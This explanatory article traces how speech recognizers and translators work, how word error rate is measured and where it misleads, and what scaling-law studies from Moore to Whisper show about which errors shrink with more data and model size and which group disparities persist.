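# Which Flaws Shrank as Speech Recognition and Translation Systems Grew, and Which Persisted

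## How speech recognizers and translators work and how their errors are counted

Automatic speech recognition converts spoken language into written text, and machine translation converts text from one human language into another. Both fields are old by the standards of computing. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe a 1952 Bell Labs machine that recognized the ten digits, spoken by one person, with 97 to 99% accuracy. Engineers have since replaced stored sound patterns with statistical models, statistical models with neural networks, and small networks with large ones that learn from far more data. They have measured errors all along, so the two fields provide a long test of the disputed claim that larger models and more data remove an AI system's flaws. Some researchers extend this claim beyond capabilities to alignment properties,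 such as honesty or doing what users intend.

### From sound to text

Most recognizers begin by cutting the sound wave into overlapping windows, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds. They reduce each window to a list of numbers, called a frame, that describes the sound's energy at different frequencies. An average word in conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds, or 25 frames. The recognizer has to turn this long sequence of frames into a much shorter one of letters or words, and nothing in the recording marks which frames belong to which letter. Four designs solve this problem in different ways. They also get their information about likely text from different sources, which considerably affects the kinds of error they make.

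The oldest of the four dominated the field from the 1990s into the 2010s. Gales and Young (2007), in *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition*, set out its logic. Given the sound Y, the system looks for the word sequence w that maximizes

p(Y | w) × P(w)

An acoustic model supplies the first factor, the probability of hearing these sounds if someone said those words. A pronunciation dictionary breaks each word into basic sounds. English has about 40, and "bat" uses three. A hidden Markov model represents each sound as a short chain of states, and the system can stay in a state for several frames to accommodate slow speech. The second factor is the probability of the word sequence regardless of the audio, and it comes from a separate language model. This is usually an N-gram model, which counts word sequences in a large body of text to estimate the probability of each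 word from the few words before it. A search program then weighs the candidate sentences by both factors.

Neural networks were first used to replace individual parts of this pipeline. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, credit deep learning with cutting word error rates by more than half. From about 2015, the field moved to single networks that replace the whole pipeline.

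The simplest of these is the encoder-only recognizer. Its encoder is a neural network that turns the frames into a more abstract representation, from which a final layer outputs one character per time step. Most such systems use a method from 2006 called connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, which merges repeated characters, so that "ddiinneerr" becomes "diner". CTC also adds a blank symbol to allow for silence and double letters. A blank between two runs of "n" keeps them separate, so the output is "dinner". CTC calculates the probability of a whole string of characters and blanks by multiplying the probabilities at each step, which treats the characters as independent of one another once the encoder has processed the audio. The encoder can take in the whole utterance, so context still has some effect. But Jurafsky and Martin point out that a CTC system does not implicitly learn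 a language model, and engineers commonly add one.

An encoder-decoder recognizer has a second half, the decoder, which writes the transcript one piece at a time. It computes the probability of each piece from the audio and from everything it has already written:

p(next piece | pieces so far, audio)

At each step, a mechanism called cross-attention gives the decoder a weighted mixture of the encoder's outputs. The best-known encoder-decoder recognizer is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calls Whisper's decoder an "audio-conditional language model". The decoder's dependence on earlier text improves accuracy. In *Exploring Neural Transducers for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Battenberg, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that, on a benchmark of telephone conversations, an encoder-decoder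 with no outside language model beat the best reported CTC systems with one.

It also makes fabrication possible, meaning fluent output with no basis in the audio. During Whisper's development, Radford and colleagues noticed that the models tended to write plausible but almost always incorrect names for the speakers. Many transcripts in the training data included speakers' names, so the models learned to produce them even though 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals who is talking. A brief extra round of training on transcripts without such names removed the behavior, with no need for larger models.

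The newest design, the language-model recognizer, feeds processed audio into a language model that has already been trained on text alone. The system in *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) has the usual parts. A speech encoder of about 600 million parameters processes the sound, a small adaptor converts the result into the numerical form that the language model uses for words, and the language model, Qwen3-1.7B, receives it along with a written instruction to transcribe. According to *LLMs and Speech* (2026), these systems generally place the encoded audio in front of the text and process both as one sequence, instead of using separate cross-attention modules as an encoder-decoder does. They also learn what text is likely mostly from written text, which is far more plentiful than the speech transcripts that a Whisper-type decoder learns from.

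These designs overlap. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) built both a CTC version and a text-writing version on the same kind of encoder, and *Pruned CTC for Memory-Efficient Large-Vocabulary ASR Training* (2026) adapts pretrained language models to produce CTC output instead of writing word by word.

### Translation

Machine translation passed through similar stages. Statistical translators of the 1990s and 2000s also combined two models, one for fidelity to the source sentence and one for fluency in the target language. Attention-based encoder-decoders then replaced them, and Prabhavalkar and colleagues note that these became popular in translation before speech recognition. General-purpose language models now compete with dedicated translators. Translation is harder to score than speech recognition because a sentence has many correct translations. BLEU, the traditional automatic score, measures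 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, while newer metrics use a neural network to estimate whether the translation preserves the meaning. People can also mark each faulty passage and weight it by severity, a procedure called MQM that *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) lists among severity-based methods. Human judgments also vary. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), two rounds of human annotation scored at most 0.51 for agreement on where the errors were, with 1 meaning perfect overlap. WMT, the field's annual competition, still bases its official ranking on human judgments. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic scores may favor systems that generate several candidates and re-rank them. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation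 Systems* (2025) reports that large language models did well at scoring whole systems, but metrics that compare against a human reference did better on single segments.

### Word error rate and its blind spot

Speech recognition has one dominant measure, the word error rate. A program lines up the transcript with a human reference so as to need the fewest changes, and counts substitutions (S, one word in place of another), deletions (D, spoken words missing from the transcript) and insertions (I, words in the transcript that nobody said). If the speaker said N words, then

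word error rate = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says these ten words: "the nurse said you should take the pills with food".

| Transcript | S | D | I | Word error rate | Advice to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the nurse said you should take pills with food | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10% | same |
| the nurse said you should not take the pills with food | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10% | reversed |
| a nurse said that you should take pills with food | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30% | same |

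The error rate counts a dropped "the" and an invented "not" as one error each. The last transcript has three times the error rate of the second but is much safer. The rate can also exceed 100%, since insertions have no upper limit. If someone says "yes" and the transcript reads "yes thank you", two insertions divided by one spoken word give a rate of 200%.

Before counting errors, engineers usually standardize spelling, numbers, contractions and fillers such as "um", so that harmless differences in style do not count as mistakes. Radford and colleagues saw error rates drop by up to 50 percent on several datasets after standardization, usually because of a quirk in how the reference transcript was typed. They also warned that rules developed while inspecting Whisper's output might favor Whisper. Error rates from two papers are comparable only if both standardized the text in the same way.

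In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) tested how much the equal weighting of errors matters in practice. Two clinicians compared 298 faulty transcripts of patients' utterances with what the patients had said, and judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate only weakly distinguished the dangerous transcripts from the harmless ones. BLEU-type scores did worse, and learned measures of meaning did somewhat better but were still unreliable. The sample excluded perfect transcripts and leaned toward bad ones, with an average error rate of about 51%, so the results are informative about single utterances but much less so about whether word error rate ranks whole systems correctly.

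Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, added background noise to 272 acted medical consultations, transcribed them with Whisper and had a language model write clinical notes from the transcripts. Mild ambient noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, from 16.54% to 17.25%, but the share of notes graded unsafe doubled from 13.6% to 27.2%. In one example, the transcript omitted the "don't" from a patient's statement about not seeing a rash. Another language model graded the notes against a reference that physicians had checked, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the difference between the two increases is too large to attribute to the grading method alone.

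Researchers have proposed many replacements for word error rate. Some of those in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* count substitutions between similar words less heavily or give names extra weight. Jurafsky and Martin report general agreement that unequal weights would be a good idea, but little success in finding a metric that suits every application. Long-run comparisons therefore mostly use plain word error rate. A falling rate is good evidence that a system makes fewer errors in total, but a rare and harmful kind, such as fabrication, could still have become more common. Checking for that requires counting insertions separately or reading the transcripts.

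### Two ways to measure a gap

The gap in error rates between two groups of speakers can shrink by one measure and grow by another. Imagine an old recognizer with a word error rate of 20% for group A and 10% for group B, and a new one with 6% for A and 2% for B. The absolute gap, one rate minus the other, has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 4. The ratio gap, the worst-served group's rate divided by the best-served group's, has grown from 2 to 3. Group A had the larger drop in errors per hundred words, 14 against 8, but group B's errors fell by a larger share, 80% against 70%. If both rates had halved, the absolute gap would have halved too, and the ratio would have stayed at 2.

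*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recognizers on recordings of Americans reading prompted sentences. With wav2vec2, an encoder-only model, the error rate was 41.6% for Black speakers and 26.3% for white speakers, an absolute gap of 15.3 points and a ratio of 1.58. With Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a recognizer built on a language model, the rates were 8.5% and 2.8%. The absolute gap was smaller, at 5.7 points, but the ratio was larger, at about 3.

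Whether the gap "closed" depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. The absolute gap is the number of extra wrong words a user can expect, but it tends to shrink whenever errors fall for everyone. The ratio shows how evenly a system's accuracy is shared, but a system that is equally bad for every group gets the best possible ratio. The ratio is also unstable at low error rates. In the invented example, one more error per hundred words for group B would bring it from 3 back to 2. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting each group's error rate alongside the relative measure, which lets readers calculate both the gap and the ratio.

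### Scale and release date

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the amount of training data, or the training compute (the total amount of calculation used in training). For the Whisper project, Radford and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 39 million to 1,550 million parameters, on the same 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, so differences among these models reflect size and the extra compute that size requires. They also trained the medium-sized model on samples of 0.5% to 8% of the data and compared it with the same model trained on all the data, which isolates the effect of the amount of data fairly well.

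Newer systems are not always larger. OpenAI followed its first Large model with Large V2, which had the same number of parameters, as *Distil-Whisper* (2023) also notes, but went through the training data 2.5 times as often and used additional techniques against overfitting. Radford and colleagues marked it separately in their chart of performance against size because it performed better without being larger. A newer system can even be smaller. In the tests by Ginjala and colleagues, Qwen3-ASR-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters, had a word error rate of 5.89% on the prompted sentences, against 7.79% for the older Whisper large-v3, with 1.5 billion. Comparing models that share a name may not isolate the effect of size either, because Whisper large-v3 takes in sound divided into 128 frequency bands, while the small and medium models use 80.

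For these reasons, comparing systems from different years gives weaker evidence about scale than comparing models of different sizes trained the same way. If an error common in 2016 is gone by 2026, the cause could be size, data, a new design, or training examples collected to fix that error. An error that persists through all these changes is more informative, because it shows that the growth that took place was not enough to remove it. Models trained the same way, however, only test the data their builders gathered. If the training recordings leave out a kind of speaker, every model in the family lacks that data, whatever its size.

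## The view that growth removes flaws

On this view, most of a speech recognizer's mistakes come from too little training data or too small a model. Clear recordings, common words and majority accents make up most of any collection of speech, so a system learns them first. Unusual names, strong accents and traffic noise appear often enough to learn from only in a large collection, and the model needs enough parameters to learn them. Engineers therefore do not have to diagnose each flaw. As they enlarge the data and the model, errors with common causes should disappear first and errors with rare causes later.

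Dario Amodei, who worked on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu and now runs the AI company Anthropic, gave an explanation of this kind in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (2023). He suggested that data contain a few very common patterns and many rarer ones, and that each tenfold increase in scale captures a few more of the rare ones. He added that this was a rough explanation and that nobody really knows why the improvement is so smooth. Supporters rely mainly on measurements, some of the oldest of which come from speech recognition.

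### "There's no data like more data"

*signal symbol measure model*, a project description from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, traces this slogan to a speech recognition group that began work at IBM in 1972. Most American speech recognition research then relied on hand-written rules about grammar and meaning, but the IBM group estimated probabilities from examples. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history with no named author, attributes the line to Robert Mercer, a member of the group, at a meeting at Arden House tentatively dated to 1985.

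Mercer repeated the phrase in *Twenty Years of Bitext*, a 2013 talk with his former colleague Peter Brown (Brown and Mercer, 2013). They recalled that the group needed text to learn which word sequences are likely in English, but little English was available in computer-readable form. IBM manuals, radio scripts in simplified English and children's books all contained too many different words for a system limited to a vocabulary of a thousand. Patents on laser technology worked, and provided about 1.5 million words. The collections then grew to 20 million words of news, 60 million from a publisher of Braille books, and about 100 million from the depositions in a government lawsuit against IBM. Their colleague John Cocke judged how broad a collection was by whether it contained "hacksaw", "pickle" and a third word that Mercer had forgotten, and only the depositions contained all three. So the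 people who made the slogan famous wanted varied text as well as more of it.

The same group applied the method to translation. They took the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in French and English, matched the sentences by length, and used the pairs to estimate which words translate which. Church and Mercer (1993) described a consensus among speech researchers in favor of learning from data.

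Green (2026), reviewing a history of the period by Xiaochang Li, reports that IBM adopted its data-intensive methods before the data existed, partly because it wanted to create a market for more powerful computers. That motive helps explain why the company committed to the approach so early. It doesn't show whether the approach worked, but by 2000 there were enough measurements to check.

### Moore's extrapolation

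By 2001 the slogan was familiar enough for the British speech researcher Roger Moore to use it as a title, *There's No Data Like More Data*, to which he added the question "but when will enough be enough?" In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2003), he tried to answer it with figures from two studies of broadcast news by Lamel, Gauvain and Adda, who had trained the same kind of recognizer on increasing amounts of speech. One of their series, from 2000, used training transcripts that a recognizer had produced automatically. Another, from 2002, used conventional supervised training.

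| Hours (2000 study) | Word error rate | Hours (2002 study) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26.4% | 0.2 | 53.1% |
| 17 | 25.2% | 1 | 33.3% |
| 28 | 24.3% | 33 | 20.7% |
| 76 | 22.4% | 67 | 19.1% |
| 140 | 21.0% | 123 | 18.0% |

When Moore plotted the error rate against the logarithm of the hours, it fell in a nearly straight line, so every tenfold increase in data removed about the same number of percentage points. In the 2000 series, the error rate fell by 5.4 points while the data grew 17.5-fold, which is about 4.3 points per tenfold increase. Getting from 21.0% to zero at that pace would take nearly five more tenfold increases, or about 10 million hours. Moore got 3 million hours from a second series in the same study, in which Lamel and colleagues had used captions to filter out bad transcripts. The 2002 results implied near-zero error at 600,000 to 800,000 hours.

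For comparison, Moore estimated that a person has heard about 1,000 hours of speech by age two, 10,000 by age ten and 150,000 by age eighty. A recognizer trained on a ten-year-old's 10,000 hours would still get between 10% and 20% of words wrong, and near-perfect recognition would take between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of listening. Moore concluded that adding more data would not bring recognizers up to human level, and that the field needed methods that learned more from each hour and so made the line steeper.

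A straight line cannot describe the whole trend, because it eventually predicts negative error. The decline in the 2002 series also slowed, from about 8 points per tenfold increase between 1 and 33 hours to less than 5 points after that. If it kept slowing this way, even 800,000 hours would leave some errors.

Another result in Moore's tables fits the slogan's original meaning. Lamel and colleagues repeated one experiment with a smaller language model, trained on 1.8 million words instead of more than a billion. With 135 hours of audio, the error rate was 37.4% with the smaller model and 23.4% with the larger one. The extra text lowered the error rate by 14 points, whereas increasing the audio from 12 to 135 hours with the smaller model lowered it by only about 10.

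### What neural networks changed

Neural networks provided the steeper line that Moore had asked for. Reviewing earlier work, Radford and colleagues write that the first deep networks only matched the older statistical systems when both had a few hours of speech, but cut word errors by 30% when trained on a much larger set of telephone conversations. Graphics processors also made it practical to train on thousands of hours.

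The clearest early test was Baidu's *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei et al., 2015), an encoder-only recognizer trained with CTC and supplemented by a separate language model. The team trained it on 11,940 hours of English speech, more than two thirds of it from Baidu's own collections. Some of those recordings had unreliable transcripts, so the team built a classifier to discard the bad ones. This cut the transcript error rate from 17% to 5% while keeping more than half of the examples. The team also added background noise to 40% of the training utterances.

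They then trained a network of 68 million parameters on random samples of this collection, from 1% to 100%. The design stayed the same, so the differences come from the amount of data. They measured errors on ordinary and noisy recordings, and readers can use their figures to calculate the gap between the two error rates, both as a difference and as a ratio.

| Hours | Ordinary speech | Noisy speech | Absolute gap (points) | Ratio gap |
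|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 50.97% | 21.7 | 1.74 |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 22.99% | 9.2 | 1.67 |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 20.41% | 8.8 | 1.75 |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 15.90% | 6.4 | 1.67 |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 13.59% | 5.1 | 1.61 |

The team summarized this as a reduction of about 40% in the error rate for each tenfold increase in data. Lamel's recognizer had improved by only 15% when its data grew from 8 to 76 hours. The comparison is rough because the recordings and scoring differ, but the difference is large. With 120 hours of data, the neural network made more errors than Lamel's system did on broadcast news with about the same amount, but it gained more from additional data and so overtook the older kind of system.

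Growth reduced errors on noisy speech without anyone having to solve noise as a separate problem. The word error rate on noisy recordings fell from 51% with the smallest training sample to under 14% with the full collection. The ratio of noisy to ordinary error rates hardly changed, and the team concluded that more data benefits both conditions equally. Larger models helped somewhat more with noisy speech. When the team enlarged one type of network from 18 million to 100 million parameters, the error rate fell by 27% on ordinary speech and by 34% on noisy speech.

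The complete system also cut the error rate of Baidu's previous recognizer from 45.35% to 22.44% on Indian-accented English, and from 67.94% to 21.79% on sentences that people had read aloud in places such as buses and cafes. The team had changed both the network and the data, so these results don't isolate the effect of data. They suspected that the variety of speakers, rooms and microphones matters as much as the number of hours of speech, but lacked the labels to test this.

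*Deep Speech 2* also contains a prediction that proved too cautious. The system's error rate on clean audiobook recordings was 5.33%, slightly lower than that of hired transcribers, and the team suspected that general-purpose systems could not improve much further on such speech. Radford and colleagues note that the best error rate on the same test fell to 1.4% within seven years. Supporters of scaling can cite several cases like this, in which progress slowed and researchers wrongly concluded that it had reached a limit.

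### The power law and its floor

If each tenfold increase in data removes a fixed share of the errors, and not a fixed number of percentage points, the relation is a power law. Most researchers now add a constant for errors that no amount of data will remove:

error = a × D^(−b) + c

D is the amount of training data. The exponent b determines how steeply the error falls, a sets the starting level, and c is the floor. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, measured an exponent of about 0.3 for speech. Since 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5, ten times the data halves the error above the floor. A hypothetical recognizer with a 20% error rate after 100 hours shows how much depends on the shape of the curve:

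| Hours | Straight line, 4 points per tenfold | Power law, no floor | Power law, 4% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 10% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 5% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 8% | 2.5% | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 4% | 1.3% | 5% |
| 10,000,000 | 0% | 0.6% | 4.5% |

In the last column, the first tenfold increase removes 40% of all errors and the final one only 10%, even though the errors above the floor halve each time. Diminishing returns like these are expected near a floor, but they can also have other causes, such as a model that is too small for its data.

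Hestness and colleagues, who also worked at Baidu, separated these causes with experiments that used roughly 50 years of processor time. For speech, they trained the original CTC network and an encoder-decoder on samples of the *Deep Speech 2* data. The exponent was 0.299 for both. A model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while a model with 87 million stayed close to the trend for much longer. Data and model size therefore have to grow together, and a plateau in a small model may reflect only the limit of that model.

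Hestness and colleagues counted wrong characters and used no outside language model, so their exponent of 0.3 does not carry over exactly to word error rates. Still, their results agree fairly well with *Deep Speech 2*. Each tenfold increase in data cut errors by 50% in Hestness's experiments and by 40% in *Deep Speech 2*.

The same team found power laws in other fields too. The last two columns follow from the exponents:

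| Task | What they measured | Exponent | Reduction per tenfold data | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Image classification | wrong first guess | 0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| Translation, German to English | wrong word pieces | 0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character of a text | prediction loss | 0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
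| Predicting the next word of a text | prediction loss | 0.066 | 14% | 39,000 times |

These measures are not interchangeable, but on these figures translation improved much more slowly with data than speech recognition did. Even within one task, the same growth in data can reduce two kinds of mistake at different speeds. In image classification, the rate at which the right answer was missing from the model's top five guesses fell with an exponent of 0.488, much faster than the rate of wrong first guesses.

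Better designs lowered the curves in these experiments without making them steeper. Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had yet to find anything that changed the exponent. The large improvement in slope since Moore's day doesn't contradict this, because Hestness compared neural networks with one another, while Lamel's recognizers belonged to the earlier generation.

They had not yet reached the floor on any real task in 2017, and they expected it to consist partly of mistakes in the labels and partly of uncertainty in the data, such as a word drowned out by a slamming door. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, estimated a floor from up to 23,000 hours of requests that people had spoken to devices at home. Their networks predicted the next few frames of sound from earlier ones rather than transcribing speech, and the researchers measured the error in those predictions.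 Two different designs approached the same floor, which suggested to the researchers that the floor comes from the data rather than the model. One of the designs, the Transformer, improved faster with additional computation, so the rate of improvement may still depend on the design.

Supporters of scaling can accept a floor of this kind, since missing a word that nobody could have heard is hardly a flaw in the recognizer. Slow progress toward the floor is a bigger problem for their view. In Droppo and Elibol's data, cutting the reducible part of the loss by 5% took 14 times as much audio.

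*Scaling Laws for Discriminative Speech Recognition Rescoring Models* (Gu, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2023) reports a similarly flat curve for models that choose the best transcript from a recognizer's list of candidates. Such a model cannot produce a transcript that is missing from the list, so the researchers measured how much of the avoidable error remained. It followed a power law with an exponent of 0.0146, so ten times the data removes only about 3% of the remainder. For models trained from scratch, an increase from 5 million to 700 million parameters made no difference, because data was the bottleneck. Models first trained on large amounts of ordinary text did better. The smallest of them needed about one thirtieth of the speech data to reach the same accuracy, and the larger ones beat the smaller ones.

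### Whisper's 680,000 hours

Before Whisper, researchers had combined seven existing collections of transcribed speech into about 5,000 hours, and had built newer collections of 10,000 and 30,000 hours with rougher transcripts. Others had trained models on as many as a million hours of audio without transcripts, but had to tune them on transcribed speech before the models could recognize speech. Radford and colleagues bet that the plentiful but imperfect transcripts on the internet would work better. They chose a standard encoder-decoder so that nobody could credit the results to a new design, and they made only two or three passes through the data, without the usual artificial distortions of the audio.

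Building such a large dataset also required careful filtering. Many transcripts on the internet come from other speech recognizers, and a model trained on them learns to produce similar transcripts. The team removed transcripts that showed signs of this, such as text entirely in capitals or without commas. They checked that the language of the audio matched that of the text, cut everything into 30-second pieces, and trained a first model to find sources with high error rates, which they inspected by hand. The final 680,000 hours included 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English and another 125,000 hours of foreign speech with English translations.

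The medium-sized model, with 769 million parameters, gave these results on samples of the collection and on the whole of it:

| Hours of training data | English word error rate | Word error rate in other languages | Translation into English (BLEU, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% | 0.2 |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% | 1.7 |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% | 7.9 |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% | 13.9 |
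| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% | 19.2 |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% | 24.8 |

Every increase in data improved results on every task. Translation went from useless to respectable with no change except the amount of data, the kind of result supporters of scaling have in mind. But the last increase, to 12.5 times as much data, lowered the English error rate by only one percentage point, or 9%. A power law with an exponent of 0.3 and no floor predicts a fall of more than half.

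Radford and colleagues gave two possible reasons. The models may have been too small, or trained too briefly, for so much data, in which case further growth would help. Or speech recognition may have been nearing the point where more data stops helping. They said they could not tell which. For English, they also suspected that the models were approaching human accuracy, where few avoidable errors remain. Larger models continued to do better on other languages and on translation, but English speech recognition showed diminishing returns from model size too.

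Across languages, Whisper's speech recognition error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in a language's training data, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.25. The amount of data accounted for 83% of the variation in error rates on a logarithmic scale. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the experiment with samples, since languages with more data on the internet also differ in other ways. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean did worse than the trend, perhaps because their scripts and structures have little in common with those of most of the training data. For translation, the amount of data accounted for only 24% of the variation. Welsh did badly despite a nominal 9,000 hours of data, because most of it was English speech that the language detector had misidentified.

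One flaw disappeared as models grew. Small models trained on many languages and tasks transcribed English worse than small models trained on English alone with the same amount of computation. Among the largest models, those trained on many languages and tasks transcribed English better. An engineer who had tested only small models might have concluded that the tasks interfere with one another and should be trained separately.

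Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, within the range of 600,000 to 800,000 hours at which Moore's steeper line reached zero, but its error rate did not reach zero. The second version of the Large model got 2.7% of words wrong on clean audiobook recordings, 4.0% on TED talks, 13.8% on telephone conversations and 36.4% on meetings recorded with a distant microphone. This is not a strict test of Moore's forecast, because Lamel's tests used broadcast news and more than a third of Whisper's data was not English transcription. Moore was right that data alone would not be enough for the recognizers of 2003. He presented such quantities of data as fantastically large, though he did not argue that they were out of reach, and one company gathered them from the internet within two decades.

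### From speech to AI in general

Amodei's recollections connect this record with the broader claims people now make about scaling. He told Patel that he was new to the field when he joined Baidu's AI group, then led by Andrew Ng. His task was to build the best speech recognizer possible, and he had plenty of data and processors. An academic researcher would have needed a new idea, but he could try the obvious things. He added layers to the network, trained it for longer, and gave it new data with fewer repetitions, and he saw very consistent patterns. At first he assumed they were peculiar to speech.

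Shortly before OpenAI was founded, Amodei met Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, who told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that the pattern was general, and that researchers mostly had to supply good data and enough room and then not interfere. He said he saw the same thing between 2014 and 2017 in the video game Dota and in robotics. He thought that robotics, which many people regarded as a counterexample, merely lacked data. An early language model by Alec Radford, who later led the Whisper work, convinced him that predicting text could lead to many other abilities.

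This is one participant's memory, told years later. His company depends on scaling, and he may have forgotten experiments that did not fit. The published evidence supports the central part of his account. Two years after *Deep Speech 2*, Hestness and colleagues at the company that produced it found smooth curves in four different fields.

Amodei himself does not claim that growth removes every kind of flaw. He said that average error is extremely predictable but particular abilities are not, and compared this to the difference between climate statistics and the weather on a given day. Asked what might not emerge with scale, he named alignment and values, arguing that training on prediction teaches a model facts about the world but does not determine what it should value.

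### Recognizers since Whisper

OpenAI continued with this approach in Whisper large-v3, released in 2023. According to its model card, the model learned from 1 million hours of audio with transcripts from the internet and another 4 million hours that the previous version had transcribed. The total of 5 million hours falls between Moore's larger estimates of 3 and 10 million, although for most of it the model was learning to reproduce the previous version's transcripts. OpenAI reported 10 to 20% fewer errors than with the previous version across a wide variety of languages.

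By 2026 newer systems had overtaken Whisper large-v3. In a comparison by Ginjala and colleagues, even the much smaller Qwen3-ASR-0.6B made about a quarter fewer errors than Whisper large-v3 on prompted American sentences.

The training data of such systems are hard to compare with Moore's hours, because these recognizers are built on language models and learned much from written text. Supporters of scaling can count that text as growth too. The IBM group was looking for this kind of data when it adopted the slogan, and Gu's experiments suggest that it can replace a good deal of transcribed speech.

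## The view that growth leaves some flaws in place

Critics of the scaling view accept most of the measurements behind it. They object that these measurements are mostly averages, and an average can improve while a particular flaw stays or gets worse. Allison Koenecke, who has measured racial disparities in speech recognition, said in Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), "Just collecting more data won't solve all problems." The critics' main arguments concern averaging, how quickly systems improve for different groups, the choice of tests and the goal of training.

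### Averages hide groups

Suppose that 98% of the words in a test come from majority speakers and 2% from a minority. A recognizer gets 5% of the majority's words wrong and 30% of the minority's. Its overall error rate is

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 30% = 4.9% + 0.6% = 5.5%

The next version halves the majority's error rate to 2.5%, but the minority's rises to 40%:

0.98 × 2.5% + 0.02 × 40% = 2.45% + 0.8% = 3.25%

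The developers can truthfully report 41% fewer errors overall, even though the system now makes a third more errors on minority speakers. Even a version that got every word from minority speakers wrong would have an average error rate of 4.45%, which would still look like an improvement.

Some real test sets are this lopsided. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues point to VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament recordings. Accented English makes up 29 of its 1,800 transcribed hours, or 1.6%, so it barely affects an average over the whole collection. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) adds that larger test sets contain more groups of people, who may disagree about what counts as a good result.

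Training has the same bias, because engineers usually train a recognizer to minimize its average loss, the penalty for wrong predictions. With the shares above, cutting the majority's loss by one point lowers the average 49 times as much as cutting the minority's by one point. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues argued in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) that the damage can compound. Users who get poor results give up on the product, so they supply less data for the next version, which then serves them even worse. In their simulation, two groups started with the same number of users and similar accuracy. Chance differences caused slightly more users from one group to leave, retraining then favored the other, and after 500 rounds the first group had almost disappeared. The simulation used a simple classifier and an assumed departure rate, so it shows that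 such a spiral can happen, but not how often.

The arithmetic doesn't show that a minority's errors will rise as the majority's fall. That would require the groups to compete for something, such as capacity in the model. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) found a likely case in *OWLS*, a study of multilingual speech recognizers. When they gave a model of fixed size more data, the error rate rose for a few languages, including Cantonese, which they attributed to interference from Chinese. But larger models trained on the same data did much better on Cantonese, so adding parameters can reduce a conflict that more data creates.

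Developers who care only about average error also have a reason to collect more speech from small groups. The first hours of a group's speech improve a model more than later ones, so an extra hour from a small group often lowers the average more than an extra hour from a large one. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) calculated the best division of training data for groups whose errors follow power laws with the same constants. In their model, the average is lowest when each group's share of the data is proportional to its share of the population raised to the power 1/(1 + p), where p is the exponent for the group's own data. With an exponent of 0.3, a group that makes up 2% of the population should supply about 4.8% of the data.

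Hashimoto and colleagues proposed changing the training goal instead. Their method gives extra weight to the examples with the highest loss, which protects small groups even if nobody knows who belongs to them. It made minority users more satisfied in a test of text autocompletion. Both remedies require a deliberate choice about the data or the training goal, not just more of the same data.

### Equal progress preserves ratios

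A group can improve steadily and never catch up. Suppose two groups' error rates follow power laws with the same exponent b, where x is the scale of the system:

E₁ = a₁ × x^(−b)  E₂ = a₂ × x^(−b)

Dividing the second by the first cancels out scale and leaves a₂/a₁, so growth doesn't change the ratio. If error rates of 10% and 20% become 5% and 10%, the absolute gap halves, but the second group's error rate is still twice the first's. The noise tests in *Deep Speech 2* came close to this pattern.

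If the exponents differ, scale no longer cancels:

E₂/E₁ = (a₂/a₁) × x^(b₁ − b₂)

In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) use this formula to separate a group's initial disadvantage from its rate of improvement. The table applies it to a better-served group with an exponent of 0.3 and three possible exponents for the worse-served group. The ratio gap is in brackets.

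| Growth in scale | Better-served group | Worse-served, exponent 0.3 | Worse-served, exponent 0.2 | Worse-served, exponent 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 20% (2.0) | 20% (2.0) | 20% (2.0) |
| 10 times | 5.0% | 10.0% (2.0) | 12.6% (2.5) | 8.0% (1.6) |
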